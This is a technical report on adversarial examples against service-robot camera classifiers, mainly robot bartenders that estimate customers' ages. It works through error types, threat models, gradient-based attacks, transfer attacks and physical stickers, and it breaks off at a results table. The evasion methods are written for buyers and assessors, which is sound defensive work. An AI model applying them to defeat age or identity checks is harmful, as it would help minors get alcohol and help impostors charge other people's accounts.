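# Adversarial examples against the camera classifiers of service robots that decide about people

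## Service robots, image classifiers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong but a human would not. An image classifier is a program that assigns an image, or part of one, to a category or gives it a score, such as an estimated age. Some service robots run a classifier on their camera images and act on its output. For example, a delivery robot stops for a pedestrian, a reception robot greets an employee by name, and a robot bartender refuses alcohol to someone whose face looks too young. When the classifier is wrong, the robot may serve alcohol to someone underage, refuse it to someone old enough to drink, or fail to detect a person at all.

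The robot bartender is the simplest case, because it makes a yes-or-no decision based on a legal age. It is also fairly realistic, since the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face software, mentions buying alcohol as an activity to which age-estimation software might control access.

### What counts as a service robot

The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2021), defines a robot in its vocabulary standard ISO 8373 as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. A service robot is one that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment", in personal or professional use. Autonomy means that the robot performs its task based on its current state and sensing, without human intervention. A camera with a classifier is one way to supply the sensing. ISO also counts the control system,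 including its software, as part of the robot. On a natural reading, a robot bartender therefore includes its age estimator, and the buyer can't attribute the estimator's mistakes to a separate product.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, sorts service robots by what they do. Three kinds in IFR's *World Robotics* meet the public every day:

- hospitality robots that prepare food or drinks;
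- delivery robots that carry goods through hotels, hospitals and restaurants, or along the street;
- reception robots that inform or guide visitors in shops, museums and hotel lobbies.

IFR classes all three as professional robots, which means that a trained operator runs them. The people in front of the camera have no such training. IFR therefore says that delivery robots in public spaces have to anticipate unsafe behaviour by people nearby, for instance by slowing down or stopping.

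Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, and hospitality was the second-largest category. The count covers a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not extrapolate it to the whole industry. It also doesn't show how many of these robots use cameras to make decisions about people, because IFR groups robots by application and by how they move.

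### Three questions about a person

A camera can help answer three questions about a person. Detection finds whether someone is there, and usually where they are in the image. Recognition identifies the person by comparing their face with a reference, such as a stored photograph of each employee. Attribute estimation estimates what the person is like, and age is the attribute that matters at a bar. NIST has separate test programmes for the last two, one for who is in an image and another for what software can tell about the image, including "How old? Old enough?".

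Detection, recognition and age estimation fail in different ways. If detection fails, a delivery robot may drive on towards someone. If recognition fails, a reception robot mistakes a stranger for an employee or fails to recognise an employee. An age estimator can't confuse two people in that way because it doesn't try to identify anyone. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, NIST's report on age estimation, that such software can work without storing a photograph. This is good for privacy, but it also means that the robot estimates a regular customer's age afresh on every visit, so it may refuse a forty-year-old it served the day before.

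### From the lens to the glass

Suppose that a woman of 34 steps up to the robot bar. One image of her passes through six steps.

1. The camera turns light into a grid of numbers. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels holds 921,600 of them.
2. A face detector searches the grid and returns a box around each face.
3. The software cuts out the box, typically turns the face upright, and scales the crop to the fixed size that the age estimator accepts.
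4. The estimator turns the crop into a score, here an age of 31.4 years.
5. The control program compares the score with a threshold, the fixed value at which the decision changes. Say it is 25.
6. Since 31.4 is above 25, the arm pours. Had the score been 24.9, the robot would have refused her or asked for proof of age.

The customer can influence only the first step, through her face, her clothes and whatever she holds up to the lens. Every later step is arithmetic on the resulting numbers.

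The processing chain can also fail before it produces an age. In tests by Hanaoka and colleagues, most algorithms processed nearly every image, but one failed on 4.3% of the webcam photographs of travellers aged 18 to 24 at the US border, against 0.2% of photographs from immigration offices. Somebody has to decide in advance how the robot handles such failures, because if it simply waits for a face, the customer at the bar will not be served.

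Some software skips the number in step 4 and returns only a yes or a no. NIST's test specification, *FATE AgeEstimation API v2*, allows both. In the tests, the yes-or-no versions did no better than estimates that the tester compared with a threshold afterwards. A number also lets a tester see how close each customer came to the threshold.

### False passes and false refusals

Given a cropped image $x$, the robot pours if the estimated age $g(x)$ is at least the threshold $T$ and refuses otherwise. It can make two errors: a false pass, in which it treats an ineligible person as eligible, and a false refusal, in which it treats an eligible person as ineligible.

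The ten customers below are invented, with a legal drinking age of 18.

| Customer | True age | Estimated age | Threshold 18 | Threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 17 | correct refusal | correct refusal |
| B | 16 | 20 | **false pass** | correct refusal |
| C | 17 | 16 | correct refusal | correct refusal |
| D | 17 | 26 | **false pass** | **false pass** |
| E | 18 | 17 | **false refusal** | **false refusal** |
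| F | 19 | 22 | correct pass | **false refusal** |
| G | 23 | 21 | correct pass | **false refusal** |
| H | 24 | 27 | correct pass | correct pass |
| I | 34 | 31 | correct pass | correct pass |
| J | 52 | 48 | correct pass | correct pass |

With the threshold at the legal age, the robot serves two of the four minors and refuses one of the six adults. Raising the threshold to 25 halves the false passes and triples the false refusals. Overall accuracy drops from seven correct decisions in ten to six, although most licensing officers would prefer the higher threshold. A buyer therefore needs both error rates, not just the overall accuracy. A working robot has only the information in the third column, since the true ages are available only in a test on people whose ages are known.

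Hanaoka and colleagues call this kind of rule a Challenge-T policy. The seller accepts anyone whose estimated age is $T$ or more and checks everyone else further. The further check delays customers F and G by a minute while they find their identity cards, but without it they would not get the drink.

Products vary widely in how often they pass minors. In the August 2025 update of their report, Hanaoka and colleagues tested 33 algorithms on immigration-office photographs of people who were not trying to fool the software. With a threshold of 25, the best algorithm passed 1.9% of seventeen-year-olds and the worst passed 52.2%. At 28, the same two passed 0.7% and 26.3%. In the trade press, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives a slightly lower best figure of 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, from NIST's May 2026 results, though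 the two figures may not describe the same group of people.

### What makes an error adversarial

Now suppose that somebody is trying. Customer C is 17, and the robot puts him at 16. An adversarial example that gets him a drink is an altered image $x'$, close to the original $x$, for which

$$g(x) < T \le g(x'),$$

while people who look at $x'$ still see a boy of about 17. The change from $x$ to $x'$ is the perturbation, and one measures it by its size or by the area that it covers.

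Some definitions are stricter. *When Not to Classify* (2017), a paper on detecting such attacks, describes changes that people do not notice and that make the classifier disagree with a consensus of human judges. For a robot, the disagreement matters more than whether people notice the change. A bright sticker on a customer's cheek is easy to see, but no human bartender would take it as evidence that he is thirty. The human standard is somewhat imprecise for age, because people misjudge it too. If C's clothes and makeup also convince human bartenders that he is 26, he has used a disguise, and the classifier makes the same mistake as they do.

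The attacker's job is harder the further a customer is from the threshold. With $T$ at 25, customer B needs to gain five years and C needs nine. Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013) that an operator can easily stop an attack that only just crosses the threshold by shifting the threshold slightly. A sensible attacker therefore aims well past it. The operator can respond by raising the threshold further, but this disadvantages customers F and G.

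Random noise differs from an adversarial perturbation. Grain from a camera sensor nudges each pixel up or down independently of the classifier, and most of the nudges cancel out. If a score is the sum of 10,000 equally weighted pixels, random nudges of one unit each will typically shift it by about 100, the square root of 10,000, while nudges in the same direction will shift it by 10,000. Real age estimators are much more complicated than a sum, but they are also more sensitive to deliberately chosen changes than to random ones of the same size. A robot that copes well with grain in a dim bar may still fail on a smaller change that someone has chosen.

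Not every wrong estimate is caused by an attacker. Customer D just looked old for his age. Lighting and camera angle also affect estimates. For people aged 18 to 24, one algorithm that Hanaoka and colleagues tested was off by an average of 3.0 years with office photographs and 4.5 years with webcam photographs, which vary more in head position and have lower contrast. In an early round of the tests, four of six algorithms made larger errors when people wore glasses. If a customer wears glasses to read the menu and they happen to add three years to her estimate, that is ordinary error. The same image would be an adversarial example if she had tried on twenty pairs and kept the one that added the most years.

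The difference between ordinary errors and attacks changes what a test has to measure. An ordinary error rate is an average over the people who happen to turn up, but an attacker looks for the worst case, and a good average doesn't limit how bad that can be. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) compare two hypothetical classifiers. The one that is more accurate on untouched inputs loses accuracy faster as the perturbation grows, so a buyer who expects attacks should prefer the other. NIST's figures aren't enough to make that choice for a robot bar, because Hanaoka and colleagues left out presentation attacks, such as disguises and cosmetics, in which someone shows the camera something meant to mislead it.

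An intruder who hacks into the computer and lowers the threshold from 25 to 15 also gets a false pass. So might someone who slips wrongly labelled photographs into the estimator's training data, which is called poisoning. With an adversarial example, the attacker changes only the input, and every component runs as its maker built it. The log shows a normal capture, a normal crop and an estimate of 29. Passwords and encryption are worth having to keep out intruders, but they don't control what a customer puts in front of the lens.

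### Where the idea came from

Attacks like these predate deep networks, the many-layered models learned from data that now do most image classification. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could get it past a spam filter and leave it readable. Before that, Matsumoto and colleagues had misled biometric identity checks with fake fingerprints made from plastic-like materials. Spammers also devised attacks themselves. In 2005 they began to put their text inside images, and when filters started extracting that text, the spammers added noise to the images.

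In 2013, Biggio and colleagues introduced a general method for evasion, their term for an attack on a trained classifier's input. Earlier work on evasion dealt with linear classifiers and a related family, while their method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient that an attacker can follow, including neural networks. They capped the distance between the altered input and the original, as a stand-in for the limit on an attacker's effort, and searched within that cap for the input with the score most favourable to the attacker. They considered an attacker who knows the model completely, now called a white-box attack, and one who lacks the model and trains a substitute on similar data, which is one form of black-box attack. They demonstrated the method on handwritten digits and then on software that detects malicious PDF files. They report that this software was easy to evade, even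 though an attacker can only add content to such a file.

Computer-vision researchers turned their attention to adversarial examples after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed, in a 2013 paper that Biggio and Roli list under 2014, that deep networks for object recognition fail on images with changes too slight for people to notice. The result was surprising because the same kind of network had been doing so well on ordinary photographs.

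Apart from the fake fingerprints, all of these attacks altered a file, whether an email, a PDF or a stored image. A customer at a robot bar has no access to the file. She has to mount a physical attack by changing the scene, the person or the lens so that the robot's camera produces the altered image. Her alteration must survive the distance, the lighting, the tilt of her head and the cropping before it reaches the estimator.

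## Stating the decision and who could gain from an error

Whether anyone has a reason to alter what a robot's camera sees depends on what the robot does with the classifier's output. A robot that estimates a customer's age as 22 might turn on a red light beside the cashier, freeze the till until the customer shows an identity card, or end the sale. An assessor should therefore begin by writing down what each output causes the robot to do and who loses when that output is wrong, which can be done without access to the model.

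### The decision sheet

Suppose a robot bartender, invented like customers A to J above, stands unattended in a hotel lobby. It has the same threshold of 25 and legal age of 18. If it estimates that a customer is under 25, it asks for an identity document, which it reads with a built-in scanner.

| Output | What the robot does | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 25 or more | Pours | A minor who drinks, and the licence holder |
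| Estimate below 25 | Asks for a document | An adult, who loses a minute, or the drink if the document is upstairs |
| No face found | Asks the customer to face the camera, then asks for a document | An adult whose face the detector misses |
| Two faces found | Uses the larger one | A minor who gets someone else's estimate |
| Document accepted | Pours | The licence holder, if the document is fake or borrowed |
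| Document rejected | Refuses | An adult with a worn or foreign document |

The rows for no face and two faces are easy to forget because neither output is an age. But even without an attack, if a sixteen-year-old orders while her uncle leans over her shoulder, the robot may use his estimated age instead of hers.

The sheet should also record whether anyone can correct the error and whether the operator will hear of it. An adult the robot wrongly refuses can show a document or complain. A false pass is over in thirty seconds, and the only person who knows about it has no reason to report it. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about false refusals and be tempted to lower the threshold.

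In a shop with human staff, a false pass has consequences for several people. A local radio report, *Seven Preston premises fail test purchase operation*, describes a check in which a 15-year-old bought alcohol at six of nine licensed premises in Preston, England. Each cashier who made a sale got a £90 penalty, and the owners risked a review of their licences. A robot bar has no cashier to fine, so the operator and the supplier should settle beforehand who answers for a sale. The law on this is covered later.

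Those figures are a poor standard for judging a robot. In Lancashire Police's *Underage test purchasing operations carried out across Preston and South Ribble* (2026), only one of nine shops and pubs sold alcohol to the young volunteers. Both samples are tiny, and officers in the 2026 operation visited premises after concerns from the public. The Preston volunteers also did not disguise their age, and they told any cashier who asked how old they were, so the same test on a robot would measure only its ordinary errors.

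### From a red light to a refusal

Real systems vary widely in how much of the decision they leave to the camera. In the mildest use, the camera only advises staff. Under the policy in Lancashire County Council's *Check 25*, staff ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, and an age estimator can make that assessment for them. According to Retail Customer Experience, MyCheckr, a standalone unit with a camera made by Innovative Technology Ltd (ITL), shows a green light when no check is needed and a red light when it recommends one. MyCheckr is not a robot, because it doesn't move anything or serve anyone.

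McConvey (2026), in *UK police deploy ITL age estimation devices*, reported in August that police in Cumbria and Lancashire were providing these units to businesses that had failed test purchases. The owners apparently pay for them, since a sergeant quoted in Asian Trader's *Cumbria and Lancashire police turn to MyCheckr to tackle underage sales* says shop owners become keen once they compare the price with repeated fines. He also says the device "removes human error". It may well remove some, but it adds the estimator's errors, and the article gives no rate for either. As a condition of its licence, one off-licence in Preston must now use the device, together with physical or digital proof of age, for every alcohol sale.

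The next step is to connect the age estimate to the till. MHouse, which supplies tills to convenience stores, tried MyCheckr as a separate unit and found that staff still had to ask for identification, which customers sometimes took badly. Biometric Update's *Retailers build age checks into checkout systems* reports that tills in two Scottish stores now pause the sale if the estimate is under 25, until the shopper shows identification or a manager overrides the pause. ITL says that disputes have become rarer, but it is describing its own product.

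PublicTechnology (2022) reported self-checkout trials in which cameras at a Tesco store and several Co-op stores estimated a customer's age in about two seconds. Customers estimated to be over 25 carried on alone, and the machine called a member of staff for anyone younger. The classifier could therefore approve a sale but not refuse one. Staff did not check customers it wrongly passed, while those it wrongly flagged had a short wait.

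The most far-reaching claims are for AI Barmen, a bartending machine with a robotic arm that its makers showed at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, in January 2026. According to TechRadar's *The 7 weirdest gadgets we’ve seen at CES 2026* (2026), it uses the customer's face to judge whether they are sober enough to drink and whether they look old enough, and it can check for valid identification if they don't. Electronics360's *Robot bartender uses AI to mix custom drinks, remember orders* (2026) repeats the maker's claim that the machine works independently in bars, hotels and airports, but does not mention age checks. Neither article gives a threshold or an error rate, or describes a test of the age check. The founders planned to build 90 units within six months, according to Charter97's *Ученые представили робота-бармена* (2026). For now the age check is a trade-fair claim,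 and a buyer should ask for the evidence behind it.

In Biometric Update's *Luciditi integrates IDV into ITL MyCheckr*, a manager at ITL, which supplies the age estimation technology, says that age estimation cannot by itself automate alcohol sales. He is speaking about the UK, and ITL also sells the document check that would supplement it, but his statement is still hard to reconcile with an unattended bar that serves alcohol after only estimating a customer's age from their face.

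"Facial recognition" in a brochure can mean estimating a person's age from their face or comparing the face with the photograph on an identity document. Biometric Update's *Recreation robots use face biometrics to serve humanity in US, Costa Rica* described the automated bar Rotender as having "facial recognition for age verification" and also scanning identity documents, so it could have done either. A seventeen-year-old who looks thirty would get a drink if the machine estimated age from the face, but not if it matched the face to the document.

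TendedBar, a self-service drinks dispenser, clearly belongs to the second kind. TendedBar offers venues four modes:

- free pouring, for places that have already checked everyone's age at the door;
- payment at the machine, where an attendant checks each guest;
- face matching after an attendant has checked the guest once;
- face matching after the machine has scanned and verified an identity document.

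In the version VenuesNow describes, guests register on their phones with a selfie and a photograph of their identity document, and the machine recognises them by face at each order. Sixteen:Nine's *Florida Start-Up Uses Self-Service Screens, AI To Automate Cocktail Orders* adds that the software compares the selfie with the driving licence. The document or the attendant establishes the guest's age, and the camera only has to confirm that the same person has come back. To fool such a machine, a minor therefore has to look like a registered adult, not just look older, and this calls for a different attack and a different test.

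### What changes when nobody is there

Suppose 1,000 adults order a drink and the estimator puts 100 of them below 25. Eighty have an identity document with them and lose a minute showing it, whether or not the bar has staff. The other twenty have left theirs in the hotel room. If there is an attendant, he sees that fourteen of the twenty are plainly well over 25 and serves them, so six go without a drink. If the bar is unattended, all twenty go without.

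The figures are invented, but the structure is general. Let $r$ be the share of adults whom the estimator puts below the threshold, $u$ the share of those who have no document, and $h$ the share of the remainder whom an attendant clears by looking at them. The share of adults who leave without a drink is

$$r\,u\,(1-h),$$

and for an unattended robot $h$ is zero. The people who make up the difference are those whom any human bartender would have served, such as a man of sixty whose wallet is upstairs.

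A refused customer can also argue with an attendant, who can see that the lens is dirty or that the robot has just refused the last nine people. An unattended machine may refuse her without explanation, perhaps in front of colleagues, and if the cause is her face rather than the lighting, she can expect to be refused again tomorrow. MHouse's experience is a reason against relying on attendants, since staff dislike asking for identification and customers dislike being asked. Human bartenders can also refuse people out of prejudice. These are reasons to watch how staff use the device, but they don't help the man who left his wallet upstairs.

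An attendant is less useful against false passes than false refusals, because a customer who gets a red light protests and draws the attendant's attention, while a minor who gets a green light keeps quiet. The green light also indicates that no check is needed. A sticker on the minor's cheek would be obvious to anyone who looked, so a venue that relies on its staff to catch such things has to make sure they still look at people with a green light. Otherwise the attendant adds no protection against adversarial examples.

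### The threat table

The sheet shows what each error does, and the table below shows who would want to cause one. It covers the same hotel bartender, except that regular guests can now register their face and a payment card, as at TendedBar. Without registration, an impostor would have only a borrowed identity card to exploit.

| Attacker | Aim | Access to the model | Number of tries | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
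| Customer who wants a false pass | An estimate of 25 or more at the age of 16 or 17 | Black-box: sees a pour or a refusal | A few per evening, unlimited on a substitute model at home | The minor who drinks, and the licence holder |
| Impostor | A match with a registered adult | Black-box, perhaps with photographs of that adult | A few per evening | The adult whose card pays, and the licence holder |
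| Third party who wants others refused | Low estimates, or no face found, for everyone | Often none, only physical reach to the lens or the lighting | One, if the change stays in place | Every adult customer, and the operator |
| Person avoiding recognition | No identification and no stored record | Usually none | Every visit | Usually nobody, or the person herself if the robot refuses her |
| Person who attacks nothing but looks unusual | A drink | None | Every visit, often with the same result | That person |

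An insider, or anyone who discovers that the robot runs a freely downloadable model, has white-box rather than black-box access. The robot can also reveal more than it needs to. If its screen shows "estimated age 23.8", a customer can change his hat or the lighting and see whether the estimate moves in the direction he wants. He would learn much less from a screen that shows only the decision.

Tries matter at least as much as access, even without any adversarial example. In the NIST tests described above, the best algorithm passed 1.9% of seventeen-year-olds at a threshold of 25. If ten seventeen-year-olds walk up to that robot one after another, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a drink is

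$$1-(1-0.019)^{10}\approx 17\%.$$

If ten different people try once each, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9% with the worst algorithm, which passed 52.2%. Whoever passes can then buy for the rest, unless the robot limits how much each person can order. One person trying ten times has worse odds because his face stays the same, so he might alter it.

An impostor can gain more than proof of age. TendedBar's machines can limit the number of drinks per person and per period, so a guest who has reached his limit also has a motive to impersonate someone else. The Biometric Update article that describes Rotender also describes a hotel in Costa Rica where a robot called Kettybot can authenticate guests by their faces and take orders on a touchscreen. The victim there could be the guest who is billed for the impostor's order. The difficulty of impersonation also depends on how the robot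 searches its records. If it compares a face with everyone on file, an impostor needs to resemble any one of them. TendedBar's current procedure also asks for a phone number, and if the robot compares the face only with the record for that number, he needs to resemble that particular person.

The third attacker gains nothing at the bar himself. He wants the robot to fail for other people, and may be a competitor, a prankster or someone who objects to alcohol. Unlike the first two attackers, he can prepare the scene when no one is around and then leave, so an unattended robot is an easier target. His victims can't avoid the attack by behaving differently, and to them the robot just seems badly made. The most likely sign of the attack is a sudden run of refusals among customers of all ages, but someone has to read the log to notice it.

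### People who are not trying to cheat

The last two rows are in the table because the people they describe can produce the same kind of image as someone who is cheating. A camera image doesn't show why a person has a scarf over the jaw. The wearer may be a minor hiding a smooth chin, a woman who doesn't want a machine to store her face, or a patient with a dressing on his cheek.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the operator adds software that flags suspicious faces. It catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, and one customer in 500 is an attacker. Of 10,000 customers, 20 are attackers, and the software flags 18 of them. It also flags about 200 of the other 9,980, so only about one flagged customer in twelve is an attacker. The other eleven are probably not a random sample of the public, because this kind of software reacts to faces that were rare in its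 training data, and some people's normal appearance is rare there.

The usual responses to fraud harm these people. A lockout after three failed attempts slows down a minor who is trying different hats, but it also shuts out the adult whose face the detector can't find, because every attempt fails. Keeping the image as evidence is reasonable against an impostor, but the woman with the scarf was trying to prevent the robot from keeping her image, which is not fraud. Calling security on the man with the dressing means accusing him because the robot made an error.

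People have reasons to avoid a robot's camera. The Star's *Two class-action lawsuits filed against food delivery robot companies* (2026) reports on two suits over robots on Chicago's pavements, which allege that the robots collect information as they travel and violate biometric privacy. Whatever the courts decide, a pedestrian who read about the suits might start to cover her face, and a delivery robot must still stop for her. An assessor should therefore check that the robot still detects people whose clothing prevents it from recognising them (the experiments on this come later).

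At the bar, the obvious alternative to judging age from a face is checking a document. Since 15 September 2026, licensed premises in England and Wales have been allowed to accept digital proof of age for alcohol. According to the Home Office's *New rules pave the way for businesses to adopt digital proof*, a customer can use a certified app to confirm that she is over 18 without giving her name or address. Businesses don't have to accept digital proof, and physical documents stay valid. AI Barmen's founders say that guests can remain anonymous, and a buyer should find out whether this anonymity covers the age check or only the record of favourite cocktails.

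The robot can treat every unclear face as innocent without allowing more false passes, as long as it responds to an odd image by asking for a document. A minor can claim to value his privacy too, but a seventeen-year-old has no valid document that puts him over 18. Grounds for suspicion can come from other evidence, such as an identity card that the robot has already seen with three other faces.

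This works for age because people can prove their age with a document. AI Barmen reportedly also checks sobriety, which no document can prove. A drooping eyelid, a facial palsy or a long flight could plausibly make a sober person look drunk to a classifier. If the robot acts on the classifier's score alone, only a human can overrule it, so a venue that wants the feature needs someone nearby who can be called over.

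## How an attack is computed and carried into the physical world

Customer C is 17, the robot estimates his age as 16, and he needs an estimate of 25. He could try different hats in front of the robot, but he only gets a few tries per evening. If he has a copy of the estimator at home, he can calculate which changes to his image raise the estimate most. The calculation is simplest for a classifier that adds up its inputs, and most of it also applies to the deep networks that real robots use.

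### Many small changes that add up

Suppose that the classifier multiplies each input number $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, and that the robot pours if the score

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

is zero or more. The attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$, up or down. He gains most by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative weight, each by the full $\varepsilon$. The score then rises by

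$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|,$$

and no other change within the limit can raise it further.

Take an invented classifier for colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, which have 49,152 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Every weight has size 0.001, and some are positive and some negative. Let $\varepsilon$ be 2/255, or two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness. Few people would notice such a change. The absolute weights sum to 49.152, so the score rises by about 0.39. If C's score was −0.20, it is now +0.19 and he gets his drink. Had he picked the signs at random, the score would typically have moved by $0.001\,\varepsilon\sqrt{49{,}152}$, or about 0.002, and he would still be at −0.20. The chosen signs have about 220 times the effect of random ones. (This ignores inputs already at 0 or 1, which can only move one way.)

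*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives how much small input changes can raise a weighted sum. If each of $n$ inputs can change by at most $\varepsilon$ and the weights have average size $m$, the score can grow by $\varepsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each stays the same, provided that the weights don't shrink to compensate. This implies that even a plain weighted sum is vulnerable once it has enough inputs, whereas others had suspected that deep networks fail because they are extremely nonlinear.

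*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation, but there are still other theories. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) discusses several of them and studies how an attacker's success depends on the number of directions in which he may change the image. Robot buyers don't need to know which theory is right, because the attacks work either way.

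The same sum also explains why a sticker can work. Suppose C can change only 2% of the image, about 983 inputs. Changing each by 2/255 gains him less than 0.01, which is too little to help. If he doesn't mind people noticing and changes each by 0.5, he gains 0.49, more than he got from the invisible change to the whole image. An attacker can therefore make a tiny change everywhere or a large one in a small area. At a robot bar only the second is practical, because he can't alter the wall behind him.

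### From a weighted sum to a deep network

A deep network has no single weight for each input. It does have a gradient, which lists how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. Near a given image, the gradient plays the role of the weights. If $g$ is the age estimator, C can compute

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x g(x)\big).$$

For a classifier that chooses between categories, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, to change the image so that the error increases. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one run of backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients during training.

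The approximation is accurate enough to produce effective attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it works because designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. In their test on handwritten digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, and people can still easily read digits altered this much. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, so a robot can't rely on low confidence scores to detect an attack.

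The gradient describes the network only close to the current image, and one large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps. After each one it recomputes the gradient and, if the image has strayed too far from the original, moves it back to the nearest permitted image:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x g(x_k)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the move back. (C wants a higher score, so he is strictly speaking ascending.) Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, compared an early version of this with the single step on 50,000 photographs of everyday objects. The single step halved the classifier's accuracy at a limit of only 2/255, but raising the limit to 32/255 did little more. Repeated steps found finer changes that misled the classifier more often.

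### Choosing the wrong answer

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, and on some tasks the resulting error is of little use. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of one breed of sled dog being mistaken for another. They therefore also ran a targeted attack that pushed each image towards the category the classifier rated least likely, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

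The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks also matters at the bar. If an estimator treats every year of age as a category, an untargeted attack might change C's estimated age from 16 to 15 or 17, and he still wouldn't be served. He needs a large error towards an older age. An impostor trying to match one registered guest also needs a targeted attack, while a person who only wants to avoid recognition can use an untargeted one. Biggio and Roli call targeted attacks "error-specific" and untargeted attacks "error-generic", and reserve "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or service.

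### Working from a substitute model

So far we have assumed that C has the robot's own estimator, which makes his attack white-box. He has probably never seen it. He can still train a substitute on similar photographs, compute an adversarial example against the substitute, and hope that the robot makes the same mistake. This often works because of what researchers call transfer, the tendency of different networks to err on the same altered images even when their designs and training data differ.

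An attack can lose much of its effect when it is computed on one network and used against another. The digit network that got 89.4% of examples wrong under direct attack got 40.9% wrong when Goodfellow and colleagues computed the examples on a second network, which they had trained to resist attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also showed a few printed adversarial images to a phone app whose classifier differed from the one they had attacked. Some of the labels changed from right to wrong, but this was a demonstration and they gave no success rate.

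Biggio and Roli point out that a black-box attacker always knows something about the system. C knows that the input is an image of his face and that the output depends on his apparent age, so he knows what kind of photographs to collect. If he can also query the system, he can use its answers to correct his substitute. But he has to collect the answers in person at the bar, so he can't train a substitute network that needs thousands of them unless the supplier also offers the estimator online.

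### The iCub study

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) applied these methods to the vision system of iCub, a humanoid research robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher who names them. The study covers objects rather than people, and all its attacks changed digital images.

iCub's software crops the image to the object and passes the crop through a deep network that its developers had trained beforehand on a large general collection of photographs. The network turns the 49,152 input numbers into 4,096 others, called features. A smaller classifier then assigns the features to an object. Only this last part learns on the robot, because retraining the whole network would demand too much computing power.

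The larger of the two test sets had 28 classes, with four examples of each of seven sorts of object, such as cups and plates. Because iCub has difficulty distinguishing one cup from another, Melis and colleagues also used an easier set of seven classes, with one example of each sort. They attacked 100 images per class with untargeted and targeted attacks, gradually increasing the permitted distance between the original and altered images. Both a linear classifier and a more flexible one became less accurate as the distance grew. In one case, a change that people could barely see caused a laundry detergent to be classified as a cup. They then confined the change to the detergent's label, to imitate a sticker. This also worked, though the change was easier to see. They did not print the sticker or show it to the robot.

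To find out why the attacks worked, they altered each training image twice by exactly the same distance, once at random and once adversarially. The random changes moved the features by 0.022 on average, and the adversarial ones moved them by 2.386, over a hundred times as far. This is the same imbalance as in the weighted sum above, but measured in a real network. The weakness lies in the layers that compute the features, which are already wrong when the small classifier on top receives them.

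Melis and colleagues proposed a defence that does not change the network. The small classifier computes a score $f_k$ for each known object $k$ and normally picks the highest. They used a classifier whose scores fall as the features move away from the training examples, and required the highest score to be positive. If no score is positive, the robot abstains from classifying the image and can ask its teacher. The equivalent at a robot bar would be to ask for a document whenever a face resembles nothing in the training data.

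In most tests, the rule made accuracy fall more slowly. With very small changes, performance rose, probably because the altered images fell in regions where the classifier had no training examples and so failed the condition. A stricter condition caught more attacks but also rejected more unaltered images, which at the bar would be images of people with unusual faces.

The rule fails against larger changes. As the attacker pushes further, the features drift out of the empty region and into the middle of another object's examples. The detergent then has the features of a cup, its cup score is high, and the condition has nothing to object to. No rule that looks only at the features can separate the two. The same would happen if C's features came to lie among those of thirty-year-olds, since the estimator would return 30 and never abstain. Melis and colleagues conclude that a remedy has to change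 the network itself, for instance by training it so that small changes to an image cause only small changes in the features. (How far such defences get is the subject of a later section.)

Although this study contains no faces or age estimates, it gives buyers a reason to ask suppliers which parts of a network they retrained. If the supplier has put a small age classifier on top of a ready-made network, "we retrained it for your customers" may mean that only the classifier has changed.

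### What printing and distance do to a perturbation

The experiment by Kurakin and colleagues is less encouraging for an attacker than Melis and colleagues suggested when they cited it as evidence that the distortions of printing and photographing are irrelevant.

A computed perturbation has to survive several changes before it reaches the classifier. A printer can't produce every colour, so some shades come out wrong. At a distance, several printed dots fall on the same camera pixel, and the camera records their average. A tilted surface squeezes the pattern in one direction. Lighting makes the pattern look brighter, darker or yellower, and then the camera adds noise and compresses the image.

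Averaging does the most harm to fine patterns. If one dot raises the brightness by $\varepsilon$ and its neighbour lowers it by $\varepsilon$, averaging the two changes gives zero and removes that part of the attack. A brighter lamp mostly preserves the differences between neighbours, so the pattern stays. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests on digital images, changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the adversarial images from two of their three methods, and fewer than 20% from the third. Blur, noise and compression could undo 80 to 90% of the adversarial images from the repeated-step methods.

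For the physical test, the researchers printed original and altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight above them in normal indoor light. Markers in the corners let software straighten and crop each picture. The table gives the results for 102 randomly chosen pictures per method, with changes of up to 16/255. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier got right after they were printed and photographed.

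| Attack | Correct, altered file | Correct, photograph of altered print | Destruction rate |
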